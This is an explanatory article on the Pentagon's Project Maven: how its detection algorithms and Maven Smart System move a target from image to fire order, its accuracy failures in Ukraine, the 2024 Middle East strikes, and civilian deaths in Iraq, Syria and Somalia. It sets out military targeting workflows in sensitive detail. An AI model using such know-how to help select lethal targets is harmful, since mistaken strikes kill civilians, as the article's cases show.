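# Project Maven in operational targeting: Ukraine, the Middle East and the Scarlet Dragon exercises

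## What Maven does between an image and a strike

Project Maven is a US Department of Defense programme that applies artificial intelligence to military intelligence and targeting. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, founded it in April 2017, and Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel, ran it day to day. It began because the military had too few analysts. American drones in Iraq and Afghanistan filmed far more than trained staff could watch, and some of the footage went unwatched, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. Google was an early supplier but left in 2018 after its employees protested against military work. Cukor then turned to Palantir, which builds software for combining data and has been Maven's main software supplier ever since.

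The Pentagon has published no good figures for that backlog. The nearest comparison comes from Maxar, a commercial satellite-imaging company, whose chief technology officer told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of the company's pictures.

Maven's detection algorithms and the Maven Smart System (MSS) are separate pieces of software, though press accounts often call both "Maven". The algorithms are computer-vision models trained on labelled images to find and classify objects such as tanks. MSS is the map-based program, built mainly by Palantir, on which staff see those detections alongside other information. At US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, MSS drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to Katrina Manson, a reporter who interviewed Cukor weekly for a year for a book on the programme. Industry sources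 told CSIS that the number has since grown. Because the two are separate, the algorithms can produce a false detection while MSS works as designed, and MSS can show a correct detection beside out-of-date information about who else is nearby.

### From a launcher in a picture to a fire order

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) divides targeting into six steps: identify, locate, filter for lawful and valid targets, prioritise, assign to a firing unit, and fire. Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, studied the XVIII Airborne Corps, the Army's rapid-deployment headquarters at Fort Bragg and the main early tester of MSS. The study draws on interviews and a development exercise the research team watched in June 2023. It leaves out operational detail because the military still uses the system, but public demonstrations and Palantir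 documents fill some of the gaps.

Suppose a satellite photographs a rocket launcher parked at the edge of a wood. A computer-vision model searches the image for shapes like those in its training pictures, and if it finds a match, a yellow box appears around the launcher on an analyst's screen. The box marks only a detection, and the analyst looks at the picture and accepts or rejects the label. The model may have boxed a lorry or a decoy. It may also have missed a second launcher under the trees, which is harder to catch because no box prompts anyone to look.

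The early versions did badly at this. In Somalia, where the project sent some of its first algorithms, the software assessed each frame of drone video separately, so the markings flickered on and off, and it picked up everything. The analysts quickly stopped using it, Manson recalled in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, an interview with Hendrix (2026). A specialist sent by the project to work beside them persuaded them to try again. The shape of the marker also took some thought, because a solid blob could hide an object on a man's shoulder that an analyst needed to see, whereas an open box left it visible. The algorithms won over some doubters when they detected a person hiding in bushes whom no human had spotted. Years later, soldiers in the XVIII Airborne Corps still switched algorithms off when they noticed accuracy falling, which Probasco considers justified scepticism.

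A gun crew needs coordinates, so the next step is to locate the launcher. MSS puts the detection on a shared map with drone video, radar and signals intelligence. Cukor said in March 2026 that before such software, staff spent about 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. That is a veteran's impression rather than a measurement, but it explains why a map that merely combines feeds could matter as much as the AI. The analyst checks whether other sources agree and whether the launcher is still there, because launchers move and satellite images go out of date. Coordinates can also be wrong. Manson describes how American troops in Afghanistan in 2001 called in a strike using a device whose battery had died. When it came back on, its coordinates had reset to its own position, and the missile hit the Americans. No AI was involved, but the case shows that a wrong position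 can get the wrong people killed even if every later step is carried out correctly.

A detection becomes a target during filtering, when people with the authority to do so judge that attacking it would be lawful and worthwhile. They need to know what the launcher is doing, who lives nearby, where friendly troops are and what the rules of engagement allow. MSS can display much of this, for instance by marking friendly forces and no-strike zones with blue boxes. Staff also use it to send the request up the chain of command. They nominate the launcher in a tool called Target Workbench, where it joins a queue of nominations for someone to approve or reject. The U.S. Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment* says the corps also reviewed sensitive targets this way in a January 2023 exercise. People still make the legal judgment, and they can get it wrong if the no-strike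 list is old or if an approver with a long queue accepts the label on the box without checking it. CSIS writes that MSS can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour, but it does not measure rigour. Manson thinks outsiders could judge this only if the military disclosed how long it spends on each decision and how many sources it uses to check each target.

Commanders prioritise the launcher by comparing it with the other approved targets. A launcher about to fire on a town goes to the top of the list, while a wrecked one may drop off it. Staff keep and rank the list in the software, but the commander has to decide what the ranking is meant to achieve. A headquarters that can process many targets may start to treat the number struck as the aim. Manson makes this point about the Iran war, citing former defense secretary Jim Mattis's remark that "targetry" is no substitute for strategy.

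MSS gives its most explicit advice when the user is choosing a weapon for a strike. A recommendation algorithm takes in the positions and condition of friendly aircraft, artillery and other weapons, then proposes and ranks those that could make the strike. In the Pentagon's demonstrations, the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel, and picks one. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that this work used to be spread over eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand. A unit that has fired its last rockets can still rank first if nobody has updated its record. If the comparison covers only time, distance and fuel, the user still has to consider what the warhead would do to nearby houses.

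Finally, someone with the authority to order the strike does so, and MSS sends the order on as a digital message. In the January 2023 exercise, the corps sent targets from its headquarters cell to the artillery's fire-control software (AFATDS) at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, where a brigade fired live rounds. Nobody had to read coordinates over a radio or retype them, which removes a common source of mistakes but also a point at which a person might have noticed an odd number. Afterwards, analysts use the same feeds to see what the strike did, and MSS can store their damage assessments.

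### Four steps, or three and a half

The claim that Maven can perform four of these six steps has circulated since 2024. Manson told Hendrix that the developers of MSS described a decision-making loop with people at six points. Computers were replacing people at three of them, and at a fourth the person was becoming a supervisor. The two counts agree if "perform" includes work that a person supervises. That is probably the explanation, but it is a guess, because Manson did not list the six points and they may not be Probasco's six steps. Sandboxx's *What is a kill chain and why it matters for modern militaries* lists another six steps from American doctrine: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess.

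The counts also measure different things, since one covers the steps software can perform and the other covers the steps people have stopped performing. Based on the functions described above, software can largely identify the launcher, locate it, propose the weapon and transmit the order to fire. That makes four steps, but "fire" counts only because it includes sending a message. Manson stresses that the commander still makes the final decision to hit. Her reporting on the division of work dates from 2023 and 2024, before language models had much of a role. According to Inside Story's review of her book, Cukor's condition from the start was that humans would keep the final decisions about targeting.

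### What the policy requires

The U.S. Department of Defense's written policy is looser than military leaders' frequent promise that there will always be a human in the loop. Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate level can vary with the weapon and the situation, and Manson reads the phrase as closer to supervision than to a person acting at every step.

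The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous one is meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected, although software may find and track candidates, alert the operator to them, prioritize selected targets and time the shot. Most autonomous weapons, unlike semi-autonomous ones, need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Michael Horowitz, the official who presented the 2023 revision, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

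With a person choosing each target, MSS's chain from yellow box to fire order looks semi-autonomous at most. MSS may even fall outside the directive, which excludes systems that are not weapon systems. The Pentagon has said little about how it applies the directive to particular systems, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software able to choose targets and direct weapons should count as a weapon system in its own right, because the directive's test concerns the human's role, not what the system is made of. That seems the better reading of the definition. It would change little for MSS while people select the targets, but it would cover a version that selected them itself, even if that version commanded only ordinary missiles.

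The directive's wording may soon change. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The purpose is to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, which quoted the memorandum. A week later, Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary to ask what would offset the risks if the revision shortened testing or curtailed human judgment. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defense bill to keep lethal force under human authority. A Pentagon official told NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that a human operator had always been in the loop under the directive, though its text does not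 contain the phrase "in the loop". The 90 days ended in early September, but no new version appears to have come out by early December, so the 2023 wording still seems to apply.

### Language models and the system's present standing

From late 2024, Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform brought a large language model, Anthropic's Claude, into MSS. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told Manson that such models can help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and work out possible courses of action. They can also search thousands of detections for patterns over time that no single image could show. An analyst studying the launcher might ask in plain English where similar vehicles had appeared in the past month and learn that one returned to the same wood every third night.

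An analyst can check a yellow box against the picture beneath it in seconds, but checking a pattern drawn from thousands of boxes takes far longer, and any false detections carry over into the answer. There is little public evidence on how well this works. Much of it comes from Palantir, including a 2023 demonstration of a scenario that was then only planned, and unpublished documents that CSIS reviewed. Those documents also describe more routine uses, such as searching uploaded files and looking up the rules for sharing intelligence with allies.

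Claude lost its place in Maven after Anthropic refused in early 2026 to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which obliges contractors to remove Claude from their Pentagon work. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, has since named models from OpenAI and xAI among those that Maven uses.

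On 9 March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary of defense, ordered that MSS become a programme of record, which gives it a formal place in the Pentagon's budget, and moved its oversight to the Chief Digital and AI Office. He set a deadline of 30 September, the end of the fiscal year. Eight days before the deadline, James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, told a conference that more than 100,000 people were using Maven, up from about 50,000 in January (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Mazol linked the growth to the war with Iran and said the Pentagon was extending the software to all the commands and the National Guard Bureau. The figure does not distinguish people who select targets from those who open the map to follow supplies, or daily users from people who have only signed up.

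## Ukraine: finding Russian forces and retraining the algorithms

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 led to Project Maven's first use in a large conventional war. In The Verge's *How Project Maven taught the military to love AI* (2026), Manson said that soldiers of the XVIII Airborne Corps were in Wiesbaden, the German city where US Army Europe and Africa has its headquarters, before the invasion started. Probasco describes a deployment to Europe within 48 hours of the invasion. Both accounts can be right if an advance party went first. According to Bateman and Manson's *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (2026), the corps reinforced US European Command, and together they set up a targeting cell and began looking for Russian armour.

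MSS helped Ukraine before its algorithms became useful. *Eric Schmidt is helping build Ukraine’s war machine* (Australian Financial Review, 2024), an extract from a book by the New York Times reporter David Sanger, describes a meeting on the Polish border early one morning after the invasion. An American official met a Ukrainian general there, carrying a tablet that ran the software over a Starlink satellite link. The general believed his troops had retaken a city. American intelligence suggested they had not, and a call to a field commander confirmed this. Some of what the tablet showed, such as intercepted Russian conversations, did not come from computer vision.

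### Why the detections failed

Kraus (2026) reports in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, that more than half of the algorithms' detections in Somalia had been wrong. They had improved since, but mostly on footage from the Middle East and Afghanistan, and in Ukraine they had to find Russian tanks in snow.

A computer-vision model learns which pixel patterns went with the label "tank" in its training pictures. Those patterns can include the contrast between a vehicle and the sand around it, which disappears when snow covers both the vehicle and the ground. The Maven team had already met this problem in the Philippines. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), another review of the book, reports that models that had a 70 per cent success rate in Afghanistan managed only 30 per cent there, because people stood in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow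 ground.

The models also could not distinguish a working tank from one that had lost its turret, Manson told The Wire China. That made them useless for assessing damage after a strike. If a wreck is still labeled "tank", troops can fire a second rocket at it and leave a working tank nearby untouched.

MSS itself was also slow, which better algorithms could not fix. Users often waited eight seconds for it to load, Manson said in WHRO's *America's first AI-fueled war is unfolding right now in Iran* (2026). Engineers eventually traced the delay to the network, which was sending data back and forth across the Atlantic as many as four times. Data packets occasionally vanished on the way, so an analyst could miss information without knowing anyone had sent it.

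### How the contractors retrained the models

The Americans began fixing the algorithms by collecting new satellite images of Russian equipment. These included the long line of tanks heading for Kyiv, which supplied many examples of the right vehicles in the right weather.

People then had to label the images by marking and identifying each vehicle. A single algorithm might need 10,000 accurately labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy*, although that figure is not specific to Ukraine. Maven had struggled with this work for years. Volunteers from the armed services labelled inconsistently, and some got so fed up that they scrawled expletives on the pictures. Commercial firms had mixed success. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which oversees part of Maven, now has a $700 million contract for labelling alone, Manson told The Wire China.

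Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and other contractors used the new images to retrain the models. In outline, to retrain a model, engineers run labelled pictures through it, adjust it until its output matches the labels, and then test it on pictures not used in training. The corps wanted this done overnight. Some of the people involved complained about 2 a.m. phone calls, while others were glad to take part.

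The retrained models went back to the analysts, who could see how they performed on that day's images. Retraining had to be repeated because a model that had learned to find tanks in February snow would face different ground in May. Probasco reports that soldiers noticed one algorithm getting worse as the weather changed and worked with its developers to improve it across a range of conditions. Probasco does not say that this happened in Ukraine, but the problem is the same.

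In 2021 and 2022 the Maven team cut more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen for use in Ukraine, and cloud computing cost $1 million a month, according to *Point, click, destroy*. The cut suggests that most of what the programme had built was of little use in this war, though some algorithms may have duplicated others. Manson told The Wire China that detection scores, which had collapsed to between 10 and 30 per cent, "started to come back up", but she did not say how far.

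### What the accuracy figures measure

The most quoted test results come from a Bloomberg feature of February 2024. *NYT* (York, 2024), a Kyiv Independent article relaying the figures, reports that soldiers could correctly identify a tank 84 per cent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 per cent of the time, and only 30 per cent in snow. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a newsletter summary of the same feature, identifies the humans as analysts working with the XVIII Airborne Corps.

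The lowest scores very probably came in snow, as Manson's own descriptions of Ukraine indicate. In some versions they came in the desert, which is hard to believe because the models had learned mainly from desert footage. According to the newsletter, the training data emphasised deserts and success rates dropped elsewhere. The confusion may have started with the deserts in the training data.

| Place or test | Reported result | Source |
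|---|---|---|
| Somalia, early algorithms | More than half of detections wrong | Kraus |
| Afghanistan | About 70% success | *Point, click, destroy* |
| Philippines | 30% or lower | The Wire China |
| Ukraine, before retraining | 10–30% | The Wire China |
| Tank identification, reported in 2024 | Maven about 60%, soldiers 84% | York |
| Tank identification in snow | Maven 30% | York |

These results can't be compared directly, because a success rate may be the share of real tanks that the software finds or the share of the objects it labels as tanks that really are tanks. The wording of the Bloomberg figures suggests the first. That measure ignores false alarms, so software that labeled every object a tank would score 100 percent.

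False alarms were a serious problem. *Point, click, destroy* reports that long after its deployment in Ukraine, Maven was still producing ten incorrect detections for every square kilometre it assessed. Suppose 20 tanks are spread over 100 square kilometres. Software that finds 60 per cent of them would mark 12 tanks but also about 1,000 things that are not tanks, so an analyst would have to look at more than 80 boxes for each real tank. The true ratio would depend on which kinds of object the ten errors include and on how many doubtful detections the analyst filters out first.

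The human score should also be treated with caution. Maven's developers found it hard to say whether algorithms were better or worse than people, because for a long time they had no baseline for human performance. They also argued that the comparison was unfair, since software can search far more ground than any analyst and pass on what it finds for a person to check. That argument is reasonable, but testing it would require measuring how many real tanks a team finds in a day with and without the software, which the 60 and 84 per cent figures don't show.

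### "Points of interest"

About two months after the invasion, two Ukrainian generals travelled to the Polish border in a convoy of unmarked cars and flew on to Wiesbaden. Lieutenant General Christopher Donahue, commander of the XVIII Airborne Corps, proposed a partnership to them there, according to The Spectator's *America’s involvement in Ukraine is finally being revealed*. By May the corps was frequently passing locations to Ukraine, Kraus writes. A typical package gave the location, its elevation and the time of observation. The Americans sent some packages over Signal, the commercial messaging app, and printed others and walked them over to the Ukrainians.

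They called these locations "points of interest". President Biden had ruled that American forces must not directly target Russians, and the United States did not want Russia to treat it as a party to the war. The corps supplied everything short of the formal approval that makes a location a target, and left the decision to strike to Ukraine. Manson told WHRO that some people in the corps thought the United States was going too far, while others wanted to help with everything they had.

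On some days the corps passed on 70 points of interest, and on its record day in 2022 it passed on 267, an average of about one every five and a half minutes over 24 hours. How much checking that allowed depends on how many analysts shared the work, which can't be determined from the figure. One officer described approving detections "in a rapid staccato: 'Accept. Accept. Accept.'" Kraus does not tie the remark to Ukraine, but it shows how cursory human checks can become when detections arrive quickly.

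The legal distinction between a point of interest and a target was often blurred in practice. Manson writes that it sometimes felt as though the United States was "all but punching co-ordinates into the weapons systems themselves". In one case, the Ukrainians' own information showed only a truck, but the Americans knew that it was a mobile missile launcher and told them to trust that and hit it. Ukraine gave the order, but the Americans had judged that the vehicle was worth a missile.

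Accounts differ on how exact the locations were. Sanger writes that the Americans stopped short of giving precise targeting data, and Kraus calls the locations "slightly imprecise". A summary by the news agency BGNES of a March 2025 *New York Times* investigation describes American intelligence as accurate and officers from both countries as planning Ukraine's counterattacks side by side in Wiesbaden. The practice may have changed over time. A slightly vague location would also have mattered little if a Ukrainian drone could fly over and find the exact spot, and Sanger names drones as a crucial source of precise data. In one case the Ukrainians hit an object 18 minutes after the Americans had identified it. Manson has also spoken of the time between an American identification and a Ukrainian response shrinking to seconds, but that comes from a machine-made transcript and isn't tied to a particular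 strike.

### Who was running Maven

Manson describes Americans operating MSS and handing over the results. Sanger reports that Ukraine also received a version of the technology that did not rely on the most sensitive American intelligence. The two accounts are compatible, since the corps could search for Russian equipment with its full set of feeds while Ukrainians used the reduced version. The evidence for the reduced version is thinner. It consists of about a sentence of Sanger's reporting, which York repeats, and neither explains what the Ukrainians could do with it. This evidence does not show that Ukraine had the system the Americans were using in Wiesbaden.

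The Ukrainians also built what Sanger calls a shadow Project Maven. It combined images from the commercial satellite companies Maxar and Planet Labs with posts from Twitter and Telegram. Instagram pictures, taken by Russian soldiers or by Ukrainians living nearby, often showed trenches or camouflaged rocket launchers. Russians who left their phones on also gave away their positions.

American staff used social media to look for signs that people in a given area were losing the will to fight or beginning to side with Russia, Manson told Hendrix. This helped them decide where to direct American support and where Ukraine might best send its limited troops and ammunition. By her account, they did not use social media to pick targets.

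### Effect on the war

Donahue told the New York Times that the war "became our laboratory". The record supports this as a description of what the Americans learned, since the snow, the turretless tanks and the slow network all exposed faults that exercises had not fixed. It is harder to establish whether Maven did much for Ukraine.

In April 2024 the newspaper judged the results mixed. Commanders had a single, usable picture of Russian movements and communications, but field commanders said it never reached soldiers in the trenches as planners had hoped. Better intelligence helped Ukraine hit Russian artillery, though Sanger credits much of this to the Ukrainians' own system. Russia learned to jam the guidance of HIMARS, the American rocket launchers that had made it easier to strike points of interest, so some rockets missed even when the location was right. Ukraine was also short of shells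 to fire at the targets it found.

Manson's judgment is also mixed. She told Hendrix that Maven "still wasn't good enough" in Ukraine, but that its supporters could argue inside the Pentagon that MSS had been very helpful. As late as 2023, a senior commander who used the software gave it a C-plus. When Bateman asked her whether such systems had made a tangible difference on the battlefield, she distinguished between tactics and strategy but did not name a result. The counts of 70 and 267 do not settle the question, because they cover only the locations that the Americans passed on, not how many the Ukrainians attacked, how many they hit, or how many their own drones would have found anyway.

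Ukraine depended on Washington's willingness to keep sharing intelligence. The Trump administration suspended sharing in early March 2025 and agreed to resume it on 11 March, after talks in Saudi Arabia. Ukraine's shadow Maven partly protected it from another pause, but that system used Maxar and Planet Labs, which are also American companies.

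## The 2024 strikes in Iraq, Syria and the Red Sea region

In February 2024 an American official said on the record that Maven had helped find targets that American forces then struck. In Ukraine, the Americans passed on locations for others to strike.

The strikes in Iraq and Syria followed a drone attack that killed three American soldiers at an outpost in northern Jordan on 28 January 2024. The United States blamed militias backed by Iran. CENTCOM (2024) announced that on 2 February American aircraft hit more than 85 targets with more than 125 precision munitions. The targets were at seven facilities, four in Syria and three in Iraq, according to USIP's *Comments*, a collection of official statements. They included command and intelligence centres and stores of rockets, missiles and drones. John Kirby of the National Security Council said the bombardment took about 30 minutes, and that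 planners had selected the targets to avoid civilian casualties and had "clear, irrefutable evidence" linking them to attacks on Americans. Two days later Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said the government had no confirmation of any civilian casualties.

### What Schuyler Moore told Bloomberg

CENTCOM's announcement did not mention AI, but Schuyler Moore, the command's chief technology officer, brought it up in an interview later that month. Bloomberg's *US Used AI to Help Find Middle East Targets for Airstrikes* paraphrases Moore as saying that machine-learning algorithms had helped to narrow down targets for more than 85 air strikes on 2 February. Moore's quoted words are more general: "We've been using computer vision to identify where there might be threats." The algorithms came from Project Maven. Bloomberg called the remarks the strongest known confirmation that the US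 military had used AI to identify enemy targets it then struck.

"Narrow down" could describe several jobs. Analysts may well have known all seven facilities already, since headquarters and ammunition depots rarely move, the militias had been attacking American forces for months, and the planners had five days. The analysts may then have used the software to pick out particular buildings or launchers inside those facilities. The software may also have flagged a site that nobody had noticed, or put a yellow box around a building already on the list. Moore did not say how many targets the software found first, or how many of its suggestions the analysts rejected. The figure of 85 matches CENTCOM's total for the whole night, so it is not a count of targets discovered by AI. Bloomberg's *Inside Project Maven, the US Military’s Mysterious AI Project* (2024), a podcast that draws on the same reporting,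 mentions only "dozens of targets".

Moore said that AI had also helped find rocket launchers in Yemen and vessels in the Red Sea, where the Houthis, an Iran-backed Yemeni militia, were attacking merchant ships. CENTCOM said it destroyed several of these in strikes that February. The software's usefulness is easier to see here than in Iraq and Syria, because a mobile launcher can appear, fire and drive off between two satellite passes, so it helps to search each new image quickly. Moore said the United States was looking for "an awful lot" of these launchers. Manson also told the podcast that mistakes at sea may do little harm, because a missile that misses a ship lands in the water, not on land where it could hit people. But Bloomberg does not say how many detections the software made or link any of them to a particular strike.

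CENTCOM had been testing the algorithms in digital exercises for about a year when Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. American forces then began operating at a much faster pace and using Maven in earnest, a shift that Moore called "pretty seamless". The preparation probably helped. The XVIII Airborne Corps, by contrast, had been repairing its models and network in the middle of a war. A seamless shift means that staff could use the software without disruption, not that its detections were right, and Moore gave no accuracy figure for Iraq, Syria or Yemen.

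Moore said that Maven helped find potential targets but did not verify them or release weapons. In late 2023 CENTCOM had also experimented with an AI tool that recommended the order of attack and the best weapon for each target, but it "frequently fell short" of humans. By March 2026 the Pentagon was demonstrating a similar function in MSS. The tool may have improved a great deal in those two years, but CENTCOM does not seem to have published a repeat of the trial.

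"Every step that involves AI has a human checking in at the end," Moore said, adding that it "tends to be pretty obvious when something is off". That is plausible when the software has drawn a box around a rock, but less so when the label is correct and the target is still wrong, for instance when a box marked "vehicle" does contain a vehicle but the people inside are farm workers. Manson also said on the podcast that a person who has to say yes or no may be more inclined to say yes once an algorithm has proposed the target.

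### The death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

The Americans struck al-Qaim, an Iraqi town near the Syrian border, among other places that night. Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old construction student, heard noise overhead and stepped out of the family home. Within seconds a missile destroyed a parked car nearby and killed him, according to The Independent's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* (2026), a joint investigation with Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm. His brother Anmar, a nurse, had to identify the remains. Three to five medical workers from the Popular Mobilisation Forces, a group of Iraqi militias partly integrated into the state, also reportedly died in the attack on the town.

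In a report in late 2024, the US military judged it "more likely than not" that the strike had killed two civilians. In January 2025 an Air Force general signed a two-line letter of condolence to the family, which did not explain the strike. A Pentagon report that July, well over a year after the strike, confirmed the death of one adult man. Anmar says the family has received no compensation.

Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) combines this admission with Moore's interview. If AI helped select the targets on 2 February, and one of those strikes killed al-Rawi, then the United States had admitted for the first time to killing a civilian in an AI-assisted strike. When the reporters asked CENTCOM about this, a spokesperson replied that an internal investigation had been thorough and that there was "no indication that AI was used at any point in the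 targeting process". The spokesperson then said CENTCOM had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the 85 strikes Moore had described. CENTCOM also said it had found no errors in the analysts' vetting or in the estimate of likely civilian harm, and that its forces had followed the rules of engagement.

Airwars sees an apparent contradiction between the first two statements. Both can be true, but only if the first is weak evidence about whether AI was used. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of the military's civilian harm assessments and reports that they have not so far examined the technology behind the choice of target. The investigators could therefore have found no indication of AI even if an algorithm had drawn a box around the car.

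The "no way of knowing" reply is also hard to reconcile with CENTCOM's own numbers. The command said it struck more than 85 targets that night, and Bloomberg reported that the software had helped with more than 85 strikes. If those are the same 85, the software helped with every planned strike. CENTCOM's doubt would make sense if the missile went astray, or if the car was an extra target outside the main list. It would also make sense if Moore was speaking loosely and the software helped with only some of the targets, which seems quite likely given that the key sentence is a paraphrase. But in that case Moore's interview, the main public evidence for AI in these strikes, does not establish its use in any particular strike. An American strike killed al-Rawi, as the military accepts, but the involvement of AI is an inference, so the question mark in Airwars' title is justified.

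### Why each strike needs its own record

Jessica Dorsey, a professor of international law at Utrecht University, told The Independent that CENTCOM's answer implied it was not keeping a record of its targeting assessments and could not trace the intelligence behind a strike. CENTCOM may still have a full file on the strike, even if its spokesperson could not match it to the 85 Moore cited. Either way, the effect is much the same for the family or an outside investigator. Dorsey argues in The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026) that a state has a responsibility to know whether it used AI in any of its strikes, and that commanders should be able to question the intelligence behind each target.

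Suppose a military carries out 100 strikes, uses AI in 50 of them, and kills civilians in ten. If all ten were AI-assisted, then one in five AI-assisted strikes killed civilians and none of the others did. If none of the ten was, the software looks like a safeguard. Outsiders who don't know which strikes used AI see civilian deaths in ten strikes out of 100 in both cases, so they can't tell whether the software endangers civilians or protects them.

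Marking each strike "AI" or "no AI" would help but would not be enough. Commanders might use the software mostly for difficult cases, such as vehicles moving through towns, which would make it look worse than it was. An investigator would also need to know whether a person had already found the object, what label the software gave it, what else the analyst checked and for how long, and who approved the strike.

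The al-Rawi case shows why such details matter. The software may have mislabelled the car, or it may have labelled the car correctly and a person then misjudged who was using it. Or analysts may have chosen the car without any software, with no way for anyone to foresee that a student would walk out of his door seconds before impact. Better training images might fix the first problem but would not fix the other two.

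Benefits are even harder to document. When a commander drops a target because a clinic is marked as a no-strike site, there is no damage or complaint, so nobody opens an investigation. To show that its software saved lives, a military would have to record the targets it rejected as well as those it hit.

Some of the means to record AI's role in a strike already exist. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, acknowledged in 2025 that the agency uses AI so routinely that it has created a standard disclosure for AI-generated intelligence products. MSS also handles nominations and approvals in a single program, so logging them should be feasible. The disclosure helps only if it stays attached when a detection becomes a nomination and then a strike, and it may have been introduced too late for the February 2024 strikes.

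### Whether such tools spare civilians

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* reports the hope that AI will protect civilians by finding weapons more reliably and keeping schools and hospitals visible on the map, which should lead to fewer mistaken strikes. It also reports the objection that technology cannot replace professional judgment. A Lawfare article prompted by the 2026 strike on an Iranian school attributes mistaken strikes to a deeply flawed process for selecting targets and argues that the US military already has what it needs to use AI responsibly and reduce the harm.

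In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) examined whether the hope was met in Maven's first years in the field. Airwars published the study in November 2026 in partnership with The Intercept, whose version is titled *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*.

It opens with a strike in October 2019 near the Syrian village of Barisha. American special forces were raiding the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, and most of the surveillance was trained on it. About 300 metres away, two friends were driving a farm worker named Barakat home from an olive press. Maven's software detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed both friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand.

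The US military rejected Barakat's claim that it had harmed civilians. After an investigation by NPR, the Pentagon opened a second review but never released the results. Manson's book first made Maven's part in the strike public in 2026, and Shabibi believes the vehicle in the book is the one Barakat was in.

If that is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle that people had overlooked, and a test of detection accuracy would count this as a success. Someone then had to judge whether the vehicle was a threat, in the middle of a raid and presumably within moments. If the software had missed it too, Barakat might have got home. Better detection can therefore put civilians in more danger when the people who receive the detections have little time to find out who they are looking at. One case cannot show how often this happens, and on another night the same software might have spotted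 gunmen on their way to attack the raiding party.

### Somalia before and after Maven

The study also uses statistical evidence. According to Manson, Maven reached Baledogle Airbase in Somalia, where American special forces were stationed, in December 2017. Shabibi compared Airwars' records of American strikes in the two years before that date with those in the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarizes the Intercept version and gives the results.

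| Measure | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

The minimum number of civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because the Americans carried out far more strikes. At the earlier rate of about 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The actual minimum was 19 higher, at 79, because the rate rose to about 0.52.

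Airwars compiles its records of alleged strikes in Somalia from news reports, US military statements, human rights groups, official replies to its information requests and Somali Twitter, according to *Back Again How Airborne Strikes Against al Shabaab Further U.S. Imperialism* (2023). The study drew 329 likely US airstrikes from those records, and US Africa Command had acknowledged 245 of them. Counting only acknowledged strikes would miss many likely ones, but a count that relies on local reports can also rise because more people are reporting. Amnesty International, one of the sources, was investigating strikes in Somalia during the second period.

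Africa Command's own figure was far lower. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties* reports that in 2019 the command claimed that more than 100 strikes since 2017 had killed no civilians. On the same day, Amnesty alleged that five of those strikes had killed 14 civilians. According to Airwars, the command admitted in April 2019, after a year of denials, that a 2018 strike had killed civilians. The official count was therefore wrong for at least part of the period, which is a good reason to prefer the Airwars data despite their weaknesses.

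The comparison cannot show that Maven caused the rise, even if every number is exact, because the rules changed at around the same time. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which removed an Obama-era requirement of near certainty before a strike (The Intercept, 2020). Donald Bolduc, who commanded American special operations forces in Africa until June 2017, said that the old standard had demanded more substantiation, including informants, video and intercepted communications, according to The War Horse. Weaker rules would probably produce more strikes and more mistakes, with or without AI. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors, as the study itself points out.

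The dates make the problem worse because about two-thirds of the "before" period, which runs from December 2015 to December 2017, fell under the old rules, while all of the "after" period fell under the new ones. Comparing only the months after March 2017 would be fairer, but it would leave about eight months of "before" strikes to compare with two years of "after" strikes.

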